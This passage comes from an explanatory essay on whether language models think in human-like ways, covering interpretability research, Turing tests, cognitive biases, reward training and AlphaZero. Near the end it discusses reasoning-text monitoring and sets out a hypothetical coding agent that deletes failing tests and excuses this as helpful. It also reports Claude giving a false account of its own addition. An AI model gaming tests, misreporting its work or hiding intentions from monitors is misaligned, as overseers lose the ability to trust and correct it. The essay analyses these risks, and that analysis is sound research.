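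People also give false accounts of how they reached an answer, so a model's false account is not by itself a sign of a non-human mind. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet none of them mentioned its position, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of what causes such behaviour, because they have no direct access to the real cause. Claude's account of carrying is also a plausible theory of how someone adds.

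The false report is therefore not itself a non-human trait, but the fact that it occurred in simple addition may be better evidence of a difference from humans. Someone who adds 60 to 36 and takes away 1 can usually report those steps, because they took them deliberately. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add two-digit numbers more in the way people choose stockings, reaching an answer by steps it cannot report.

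### Recalling facts and planning rhymes

Other computations look more like human reasoning. A person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might think of Texas and then of Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two steps in Claude. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Their diagram of the computation also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a simple association alongside the two-step route.

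Rhyme is a harder test, because a model that writes one token at a time could reach the end of a line and only then look for a rhyme. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line leading to "habit" instead, with different words before it. They also inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" while the model completed 25 other poems, and it ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

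The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed the others or the model doesn't always plan. But the experiment refutes the idea that a system trained to predict the next token can't look further ahead. It doesn't show why the model learned to plan. Poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, so planning may help the model predict their poems. Or planning may be a good way for any system to write verse, human or not.

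### A shared workspace

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, is one explanation of why people can report some of their mental processes and not others. It holds that specialised processes do most of the brain's work outside awareness, while a small amount of information becomes available to many of them at once. People can talk about this information, hold it in mind and reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Claude models contain something that plays a similar role.

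They looked for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated

*J* = average of ∂(activity in the final layer) / ∂(activity in this layer)

over positions in 1,000 texts. The derivative measures how much a small change in one layer would change the final layer, where the network computes its probabilities for the next token. From *J*, the team obtained a pattern for every token in the model's vocabulary, and could then list the tokens whose patterns were strongest at any point. Averaging over many texts matters because it picks out what the model is generally ready to talk about, rather than what it is about to say in one context.

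One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the list, though neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer did, which suggests the model used the animal to work out the number.

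The patterns affected only some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Usual response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
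| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The model could write Spanish without using the pattern for "Spanish", much as native speakers don't need to think about which language they are speaking. It could also break lines at the right width without using the patterns for numbers. No numbers appeared in the list during this task, and changing the number patterns had no effect. But when the model had to report how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and swapping the number patterns changed its answer from 46 to 65.

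The workspace can also hold the intermediate results of a calculation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the list in successive layers of Opus 4.5. A person would go through the same values in the same order. If Opus 4.5 adds as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, which nobody has shown, it follows the same sequence of operations as a person but carries out each one in a non-human way. Whether a model reasons in human steps would then depend on how finely we divide them.

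When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from a wide band of layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. It could still judge the sentiment of a text or answer multiple-choice questions about facts. It did better on mathematics problems when it wrote out its working, presumably because it then didn't have to keep those results in the workspace.

The method finds only concepts that a single token can name, so it would miss anything like a mental image, and it can't show how the concepts in the workspace relate to each other. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one swap could redirect several operations, so that replacing France with China would change the capital, the language and the continent. Only 76 of 192 such swaps worked, or 101 at double strength, and swaps of number words did especially badly. The researchers also don't know what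 determines whether a piece of information enters the workspace.

The model's workspace also differs from the brain's. In the theory, loops of activity sustain a thought in the human workspace, whereas information passes through a language model's layers once for each token. A model can also look back at its earlier activity almost without loss, while human working memory fades within seconds. The model's workspace was already present after pretraining, before the model acquired the Assistant's point of view, so it can't be just a trait of the Assistant character. In people, conscious access is much harder to separate from a sense of self.

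In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, describe several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, which revised its report partly in response to their questions. The experiments concern what information the model can report and use, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it feels anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also points out that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

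The reason for the resemblance is also unclear. A shared store lets a network work out a result once and use it for many purposes, which would help any system that has to reason flexibly. But the model also learned from text in which people state intermediate conclusions and build on them. Its workspace could therefore have developed independently because it is useful, or it could have been learned from human writing, and these experiments can't distinguish between the two.

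### How much the methods explain

Tracing explains only a small part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. By a standard error measure, the substitute network missed about 22% of the internal activity it was meant to reproduce in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a substitute in place of a smaller research model, it chose the same next token as the original only half the time. These figures date from March 2025.

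The diagrams do not explain how the network selects which earlier tokens to draw on at each point, although this is sometimes the crucial step. For example, when asked what year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The diagram showed that it chose B because B was marked internally as the correct answer, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

The workspace patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but they can strongly affect the model's answers. In a test on 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of each intermediate concept into a workspace part and a remainder. Swapping the workspace part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they held the workspace patterns fixed, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time.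 But the activity outside the workspace supports much of the model's ordinary writing, and researchers have no comparable account of it.

These methods are also more likely to find steps people would recognise. Researchers label features with human concepts, and the workspace method produces a list of words. A step with no human name is likely to show up as a feature nobody can label, or as part of the error. Addition was an exception because the researchers could plot how each feature responded to all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Even for addition, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that meant "ends in 5" when they had only example texts to go on. For a task such as diagnosing an illness or judging an argument, nobody can list all the possible cases, so a non-human step would be much easier to miss.

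## Do models succeed and fail where people do?

For tasks that are too complex to trace, researchers can compare a model's answers with a doctor's or a juror's. As in Marr's work on vision, they may learn more from the mistakes than from the right answers.

### Why equal scores prove little

A person and a model can get the same score whether or not they miss the same questions. Suppose each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will miss about four questions in common, because the model will miss about 20% of the 20 questions the person missed. If they miss 15 in common, something makes those questions hard for both.

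In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives further reasons to distrust test scores. A model may have seen the questions during training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A model may also be right for the wrong reason. In 2018, researchers reported that a network for classifying photographs of skin lesions was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training images. People who write exams for humans also assume that no candidate has memorised thousands of books.

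In her 2025 NeurIPS conference talk, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, Mitchell says AI researchers should borrow methods from the study of babies and animals, which she also calls "alien intelligences". One famous case from animal psychology is Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reacting to tiny movements that questioners made when he reached the right number of taps. Testing him on more sums in the usual way would not have revealed this, because the questioners normally knew the answers.

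The equivalent checks for a language model are which questions it gets wrong, whether small changes to a question cause it to make mistakes, and how much training it needed.

### Passing for human

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's game, giving judges five minutes to question a person and a machine at the same time. In one version, they told the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Without this character in the instructions, judges picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 15-minute conversations, and judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

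Judges would have to guess between a person and a perfect copy, so the copy would win only half the time. GPT-4.5 won more often because it matched the judges' idea of a person better than the real people did. Judges took typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, and a model can produce both on request. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead of intelligence. The same network seemed much more human when instructed to play a different character, which fits the persona theory.

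Judges who can't tell a model's answers from a person's may be missing differences that exist. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 people then tried to tell the human answers from the machine ones. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people asked to pick the human answer scored 1.10 when the other answer came from GPT-4 and 0.27 when it came from GPT-5.

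Yet a simple statistical model, using features such as length, typos and punctuation, separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4. GPT-5 was also a much better judge than people, with a score of 2.01. So most of the difference remained, but people had largely stopped noticing it. The difference may not be very deep, though, because someone who types carefully would look more like GPT-5 on these measures without thinking any differently.

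Zhao and colleagues also asked the judges to explain their choices. GPT-5's explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices, while people's explanations matched theirs more closely. This suggests that people had better insight into their own reasons on this task, although the stocking experiment showed that they can be badly wrong about them.

### Taking longer over the same problems

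Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 experiment in which Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem. The team timed the people and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles about how one coloured grid turns into another took the most of both.

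*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, the correlation averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem and was 0.97 across the seven kinds. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on only seven points and almost any solver would need more steps for a grid puzzle than for a sum.

Hu and Wang also summarise the objections. Vankov and colleagues found that models can write at length even about 2 + 2, so token counts may partly reflect wordiness. Dujmović argued that two systems can both need more processing for the same problems without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they weren't claiming that models and people follow the same procedure.

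Hu and Wang tested the objection about wordiness by comparing sums with and without a carry. People took longer on sums with a carry when they were written in numerals, but not reliably longer when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, showed the same pattern in the number of tokens it used, which a general habit of wordiness wouldn't explain. This is compatible with the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds without carrying, because a model may follow the school method in its written working while doing each small sum inside the network in another way.

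*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) uses problems whose difficulty isn't visible from their form, because a hard problem could slow down any solver. In each problem, the solver reads two observations and picks which of two events better explains them. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The official answer is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone.

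Arthur gave 160 such problems to 120 people and eight models. After he controlled for problem length, the correlations between people's times and models' token counts ranged from 0.20 to 0.55. Token counts therefore accounted for 4% to 30% of the remaining variation in people's times, so the resemblance is real but loose.

The models also tended to fail where people did. On problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right, people were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes these shared errors as evidence that the models were reasoning instead of recalling memorised answers. But 47.8% is about what people would get by guessing between two options, so some of the problems may be ambiguous or have a doubtful official answer. Alec, for example, could have jumped up in front of everyone. If people and models gave the same "wrong" answer to such problems, that wouldn't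 show that they share a weakness.

### Biases that come and go

A shared mistake that a good reasoner would have no reason to make is better evidence of human-likeness than a shared difficulty. For example, people accept bad arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion. One such argument is that all birds have feathers and penguins have feathers, so penguins are birds. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that feather dusters are birds. Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models show the same bias. On several kinds of logic problem, both people and models did better when the logically correct answer was also believable.

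The models may have picked up this bias from human writing, which contains many bad arguments for true conclusions. But it could also arise in any system that uses its knowledge of the world to judge arguments, since an argument with an absurd conclusion usually has a flaw. The bias is human-like under either explanation, but only under the first did the models get it from people.

Language models lost some human-like biases as they improved. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, found that earlier models made the intuitive mistakes that people make, but ChatGPT did not.

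Models can also be more prone to a human weakness than people are. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* examines nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented, such as selecting one option in advance. With extra reasoning, the strongest models resisted nudges about as well as people, who are still fairly easy to nudge. But the extra reasoning was expensive. When one option was already selected, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run on its low reasoning setting as on its minimal setting.

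### How well models predict human answers

Developers can also train a model to imitate people's choices directly. Binz and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) built Centaur by further training Meta's Llama model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur usually predicted new participants' choices better than models psychologists had designed for the particular tasks.

Critics doubted that this made Centaur a model of how people think. Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it could repeat hundreds of digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people typically manage about seven. When Liu and Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose option A, Centaur often still chose the answer that had been correct in the original task. This suggests that it had learned patterns in the experiments that let it predict people's choices without following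 the instructions they followed. Centaur's fit shows that much human behaviour in such experiments is predictable, but a system can predict it without having human limits.

A broader test uses models that nobody trained for this purpose. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, the same questions as people in 258 experiments on common sense. Many of the questions, such as who deserves blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, have no correct answer. The score is R², the share of the variation in people's average answers that the model's average answers account for.

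| Material in the experiment | Best model | One group of people predicting another |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The human figures are estimates from splitting the original participants into two groups. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with new people, their answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This gap is smaller but still substantial. A mind with nothing in common with people would be unlikely to reach 0.6, but a close copy of human cognition should score considerably higher.

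Wu and colleagues found no sign that models differ from people because they are better at the tasks, based on the 11 experiments for which the original papers reported accuracy. People averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be chance, and Gemini's answers were most human-like where it did best relative to people. But in the studies of reading times, models that predicted words better than people became less human-like. The two results are compatible because a model can become more human-like as its performance rises to the human level, then less so as it improves further.

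Larger models matched people's answers more closely, but progress was much slower than on tests of mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because developers can automatically reward correct answers in mathematics and coding, but not in judgements about blame. They also found that a model asked the same question repeatedly gives much the same answer, whereas people disagree with each other.

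Stories also vary less when models write them. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) reviews a study in which people and five models wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. The researchers measured each story's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token. Measured with Qwen3-VL, one of the five models, the human stories had a perplexity of about 14, while the other models' stories had a perplexity between 3 and 4. The human stories also scored slightly higher for coherence, so incoherence doesn't explain why they were harder to predict.

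### Differences that newer models have lost

In 2022, researchers found that small language models such as GPT-2 handled "The keys that the man holds are for his car" almost perfectly. But their accuracy fell below chance when a few words separated "man" from "holds", as in "the man near the cabinet holds". People usually do better. As Lappin recounts, Lampinen later pointed out that people in such experiments receive instructions, whereas the models had received none. With two worked examples in the prompt, a larger model called Chinchilla matched or beat people on these sentences. Part of the apparent difference between people and models came from testing them differently, which is the kind of mistake Mitchell's methods are meant to prevent.

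Another difference, which has shrunk but not disappeared, is that models do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was likely text, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely. The procedure is the same for both, so a person following it letter by letter would have little reason to do so much worse on the unlikely messages. When McCoy's team tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in 2024, it was more accurate overall, but it still did better on likely messages and used fewer tokens to decode them. Training for correct answers had reduced the influence of next-word prediction but not removed it.

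### Differences that remain

Mitchell describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but a solver who subtracts the five smaller ones will answer 185. All the models tested did substantially worse with such details added. Chatbots have made similar mistakes with altered riddles. In 2024, when asked how a farmer could take one goat across a river, several of them included extra crossings in their answers, as if the wolf and the cabbage from the traditional puzzle were there too.

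Children also make mistakes like these, which may look non-human. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils combined the numbers to get an answer. They had learned that school problems normally use every number in the question, much as a model might. The models are odd because they can also solve problems far too hard for those children. To show that an error is non-human, researchers need to give the altered problem to people as well, preferably people who can solve the harder problems that the model can.

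In 2025, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues compared the rules that models and people stated when solving puzzles. Each puzzle used several pairs of coloured grids to illustrate a rule, which the solver had to apply to a new grid. Suppose the intended rule is to remove the top shape. If that shape also has the highest colour code in every example, a solver could get the right answer by removing the shape with the highest code. When the grids were presented as text, the best models were as accurate as people, but the models' stated rules relied on such shortcuts much more often than people's did.

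With images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, though they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate how well they grasp the idea in text and underestimate it in images. But the evidence about shortcuts comes from the models' own explanations, which can be false, as Claude's explanation of how it did addition was. It would be more convincing to trace the models' computation or test them on new grids where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

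Mitchell calls the uneven abilities that such tests reveal "jagged intelligence." A person's skill at one task is usually a good guide to their skill at similar tasks, but she argues that this is much less true of AI systems. Wu and colleagues found that models' resemblance to people is also uneven. Gemini's answers matched people's almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others, sometimes when the experiments came from the same paper. The match was worst in physical reasoning about images and videos. So neither "human-like" nor "alien" describes such a model as a whole, and resembling people on one task is weak evidence that it will resemble them on another.

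Lappin concludes that models rely mainly on recognising patterns and reason poorly outside familiar subjects. His evidence on language is stronger than his evidence on reasoning, much of which comes from models such as BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, which newer reasoning models outperform. One of the planning studies he cites didn't test people, so it can't show that they would have done better.

### How much learning a model needs

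The largest remaining difference may be how much material each learner needs. By Oh and Linzen's figures, Llama 3's training text contained more than 100,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has encountered, even allowing for tokens being shorter than words. Mitchell quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways. Llama 3 also learned about law, medicine and programming in several languages, so it didn't need all that text to speak like a 12-year-old. Children also learn from sights, sounds and conversation, which a word count leaves out. And if Karpathy is right that evolution gives children a head start, part of pretraining corresponds to evolution rather than childhood.

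A fairer comparison gives models and people a similar amount of language. Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge competition have trained networks on 100 million words or fewer, and the best networks have learned a good deal of English grammar. Networks can therefore learn some of what children learn about language from a human amount of text, but no model trained on that amount has yet matched a 12-year-old's general competence.

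A trained model can also learn quickly from a prompt, as Chinchilla did from two example sentences, but this ability depends on the enormous amount of text it was trained on. What the model learns from the prompt is lost when the session ends unless developers save it or train the model on it, whereas a child who understands how to carry the 1 can still do it the next day.

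## Does training by reward make thinking less human?

A model that learns by imitating text does best when it matches people, including their mistakes, while reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most reward. Suppose that in one chess position 90% of grandmasters play move A, which wins half the time, 10% play B, which wins 60% of the time, and nobody plays C, which wins 70% of the time. A network trained to predict grandmasters' moves does best by assigning probabilities of 90% to A, 10% to B and zero to C, while a network trained to win does best by always playing C. But training can reward C only if the network sometimes tries it, and a network that began by imitating grandmasters might never do so.

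The camps therefore expect different results from further training. If reward moves models away from human methods, the resemblances researchers find today could fade, as people who expect an alien mind would predict. If reward mostly selects from what a model already learned from people, a human-like character could survive a lot of this training. If the world leads all capable learners to similar ideas, a system trained only on results should still develop many that people recognise.

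### The era of experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver, his former student, want AI to depend much less on human examples. In a 2019 essay described in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton argued that the biggest advances in AI came from machines using huge amounts of computing power to improve themselves, rather than from people building in their own insights. Silver and Sutton (2025) apply this lesson to language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science, and that existing text doesn't contain theorems nobody has proved.

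Silver and Sutton also think human judgement limits what a model can learn. If an expert scores cake recipes before anyone bakes them, training will never favour a good recipe that the expert underrates. Training can favour that recipe if the reward comes from people who eat the cake and report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call this a grounded reward because it measures what an action led to. People can still supply it without understanding why the recipe works.

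Their main example outside games is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about a thousand times as many (100 million) by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton expect models' thinking to change too. A model can use its chain of thought to carry out any computation, and they consider it highly unlikely that human language is the best notation for this. They add that a model trained on human text also learns human errors. A model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and only interaction with the world could have corrected that error.

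But people also went from explaining nature with spirits to explaining it with quantum mechanics through contact with the world, so a machine that tests its ideas by experiment is learning in a rather human way. Silver and Sutton make this comparison too. They also want agents to keep learning for years, as animals do. That would remove one of the differences Karpathy lists between animals and language models. Training by reward could therefore lead AI to learn less human things in a more human way.

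They accept that AI may become harder to interpret as it moves away from human ways of thinking. Most of their successful examples come from games and other closed problems, where a program can judge the result exactly. They admit that earlier systems of this kind never moved on to open-ended problems. Games are still the best place to see what reward does without human examples.

### What self-play teaches

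AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. It started with random moves, played against itself, and learned from who won. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network to predict the moves of human professionals. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse.

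AlphaZero, its successor, learned chess in the same way. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its network for concepts that human players use. They found many strong correspondences, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This is good evidence for convergence, since human writing can't explain the match. However, a search for human concepts can't show whether the network also uses concepts that humans don't have.

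Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for the others. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the network's activity along the line it preferred with its activity along a worse line. For each concept, they looked for a pattern *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

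*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activity in the preferred line and *z*⁻ the activity in the worse one. A pattern that meets this condition may represent something AlphaZero was trying to achieve, such as more active pieces. In some cases they reversed the inequality, to find things it was trying to avoid.

Most of these patterns were useless or familiar, so the team filtered them. For each pattern, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving that pattern, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the patterns. They then kept only patterns they could reconstruct better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

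Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts without being told what they were. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
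| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%, counting an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. With four players, some of the gain could come from easier puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Testing a second group that had studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would help separate this from learning the concepts.

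In one puzzle, the new idea was to combine provoking a weakness with sacrificing the queen for a long-term advantage. Strong players know both techniques but rarely combine them like this. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

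So AlphaZero's knowledge is partly non-human in a fairly mild sense. It includes unusual combinations of ideas that people have separately, and experts seem able to learn some of them from examples. This study can't show how much of the rest they could learn, because the filters favoured ideas that pass easily from one learner to another and the team could test only 13.

### Losing to a player that amateurs can beat

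Learning without people can also leave weaknesses that people don't have. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, also learned by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, but it lost to amateurs.

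A Go player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo didn't respond to the danger in time and lost the whole ring. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs.

The weakness proved surprisingly hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to resist an adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the new defence. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, won 81% of its games against it, at a setting where KataGo is still superhuman. The new attack used another ring. People see these rings as minor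 variations on one trick, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against them all.

The team also replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a quite different type, and the attack still worked. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays opponents that are as strong as itself and reason the same way may never reach the positions that would expose a bad rule for judging whether a group is safe.

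The comparison with people isn't quite fair. Nobody can practise for millions of moves against a grandmaster who never changes, so people may have blind spots that no one has found. A grandmaster would also get suspicious after losing the same way twice, whereas KataGo's parameters stay fixed between games. But these objections don't explain why KataGo lost to something that amateurs handle easily, or why so much extra training taught it individual rings instead of the general idea.

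If Tseng's team is right, the gap comes from a lack of varied opponents, not from reward alone. Language models train on far more varied material, the writing of millions of people, before any reward training starts. This may prevent some gaps of this kind, but it also makes it harder to tell what reward has changed.

### What happens to the reasoning text

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, came close to testing reward alone on a language model. In January 2025 it described R1-Zero, a pretrained model that it then trained without worked examples, using only rewards for correct answers and for setting out reasoning in a fixed format. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning text mixed languages and was often hard to read. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek started with readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly reduced the model's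 accuracy.

That small loss fits Silver and Sutton's view that human language isn't the ideal notation for thought. But messy reasoning in two human languages is still far from non-human. Bilingual people also switch languages when they talk to themselves, and few strangers could follow a mathematician's scratch paper.

AI researchers call a private language of that sort "neuralese". Reasoning written in it helps the model solve problems but means nothing to a human reader. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory rules it out. If the network treats the chain of thought as the Assistant's own thoughts, the text should stay readable, because characters in human writing think in human language. If the network treats it only as text that helps produce the Assistant's reply, the theory gives no reason to expect it to stay readable.

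OpenAI relies on this text to check what its models are doing. Pachocki explains that if training rewards only the result, and nobody rewards or penalises the reasoning, the model gains nothing directly by leaving bad intentions out of its reasoning. In September 2026 he wrote that this kind of monitoring was still critical for GPT-6 Astra and related models, but that OpenAI could rely on it less and less. He gave three causes:

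- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at controlling it.
- Better pretraining has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

None of these means that the text has turned into neuralese, but readable text may still reveal less of what determines the answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer. Reward is also not the only cause, since Pachocki attributes the growth in unwritten reasoning to pretraining.

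If training rewards only answers, the model's reasoning text can drift away from clear, human-looking writing, as it did in R1-Zero. Developers can keep the text readable by also rewarding it for looking clear and human, but its human appearance is then weaker evidence that the model thinks in a human way.

### Can pressure bend a good character?

Pachocki's main objection to relying on personas is that a good one may not last through further training. He discusses methods that focus a model on the "aligned" part of what it learned in pretraining, and gives the persona selection model as an example. He argues that if a model that generally thinks well-meaning thoughts gets enough training on very hard goals, it can learn motivated reasoning, adjusting those thoughts until they allow whatever achieves the goal.

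Suppose developers reward a coding agent when a program passes its tests. In most attempts, the agent looks for the bug. In a few, it reasons that the failing tests must be out of date and that the user would surely want them removed, so removing them is helpful. If the remaining tests pass and the deletion goes undetected, training makes the agent more likely both to delete tests and to excuse it this way. After many rounds, the agent may still write about helping the user, but it will conclude that deleting tests is helpful whenever it needs to delete them to get the reward.

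The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Pachocki says only that OpenAI "likely saw" an example in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model, and his essay reports no experiment that distinguishes distorted reasoning from a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

Even if he is right, the model has not necessarily become less human. People are very good at finding principled reasons for what they already want to do, and pretraining text is full of examples. Marks and colleagues could say that training had selected a different character, one who rationalises. That would still be a problem for developers who had counted on keeping the original one.

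### Selecting old abilities or creating new ones

The counterargument is that later training adds little that is fundamentally new. A model pretrained on both good and bad code can write either, but it often writes mediocre code because mediocre code is common. Reward can make the model write good code more often without teaching it how. The more a model relies on what it learned in pretraining, the better the persona theory should fit it.

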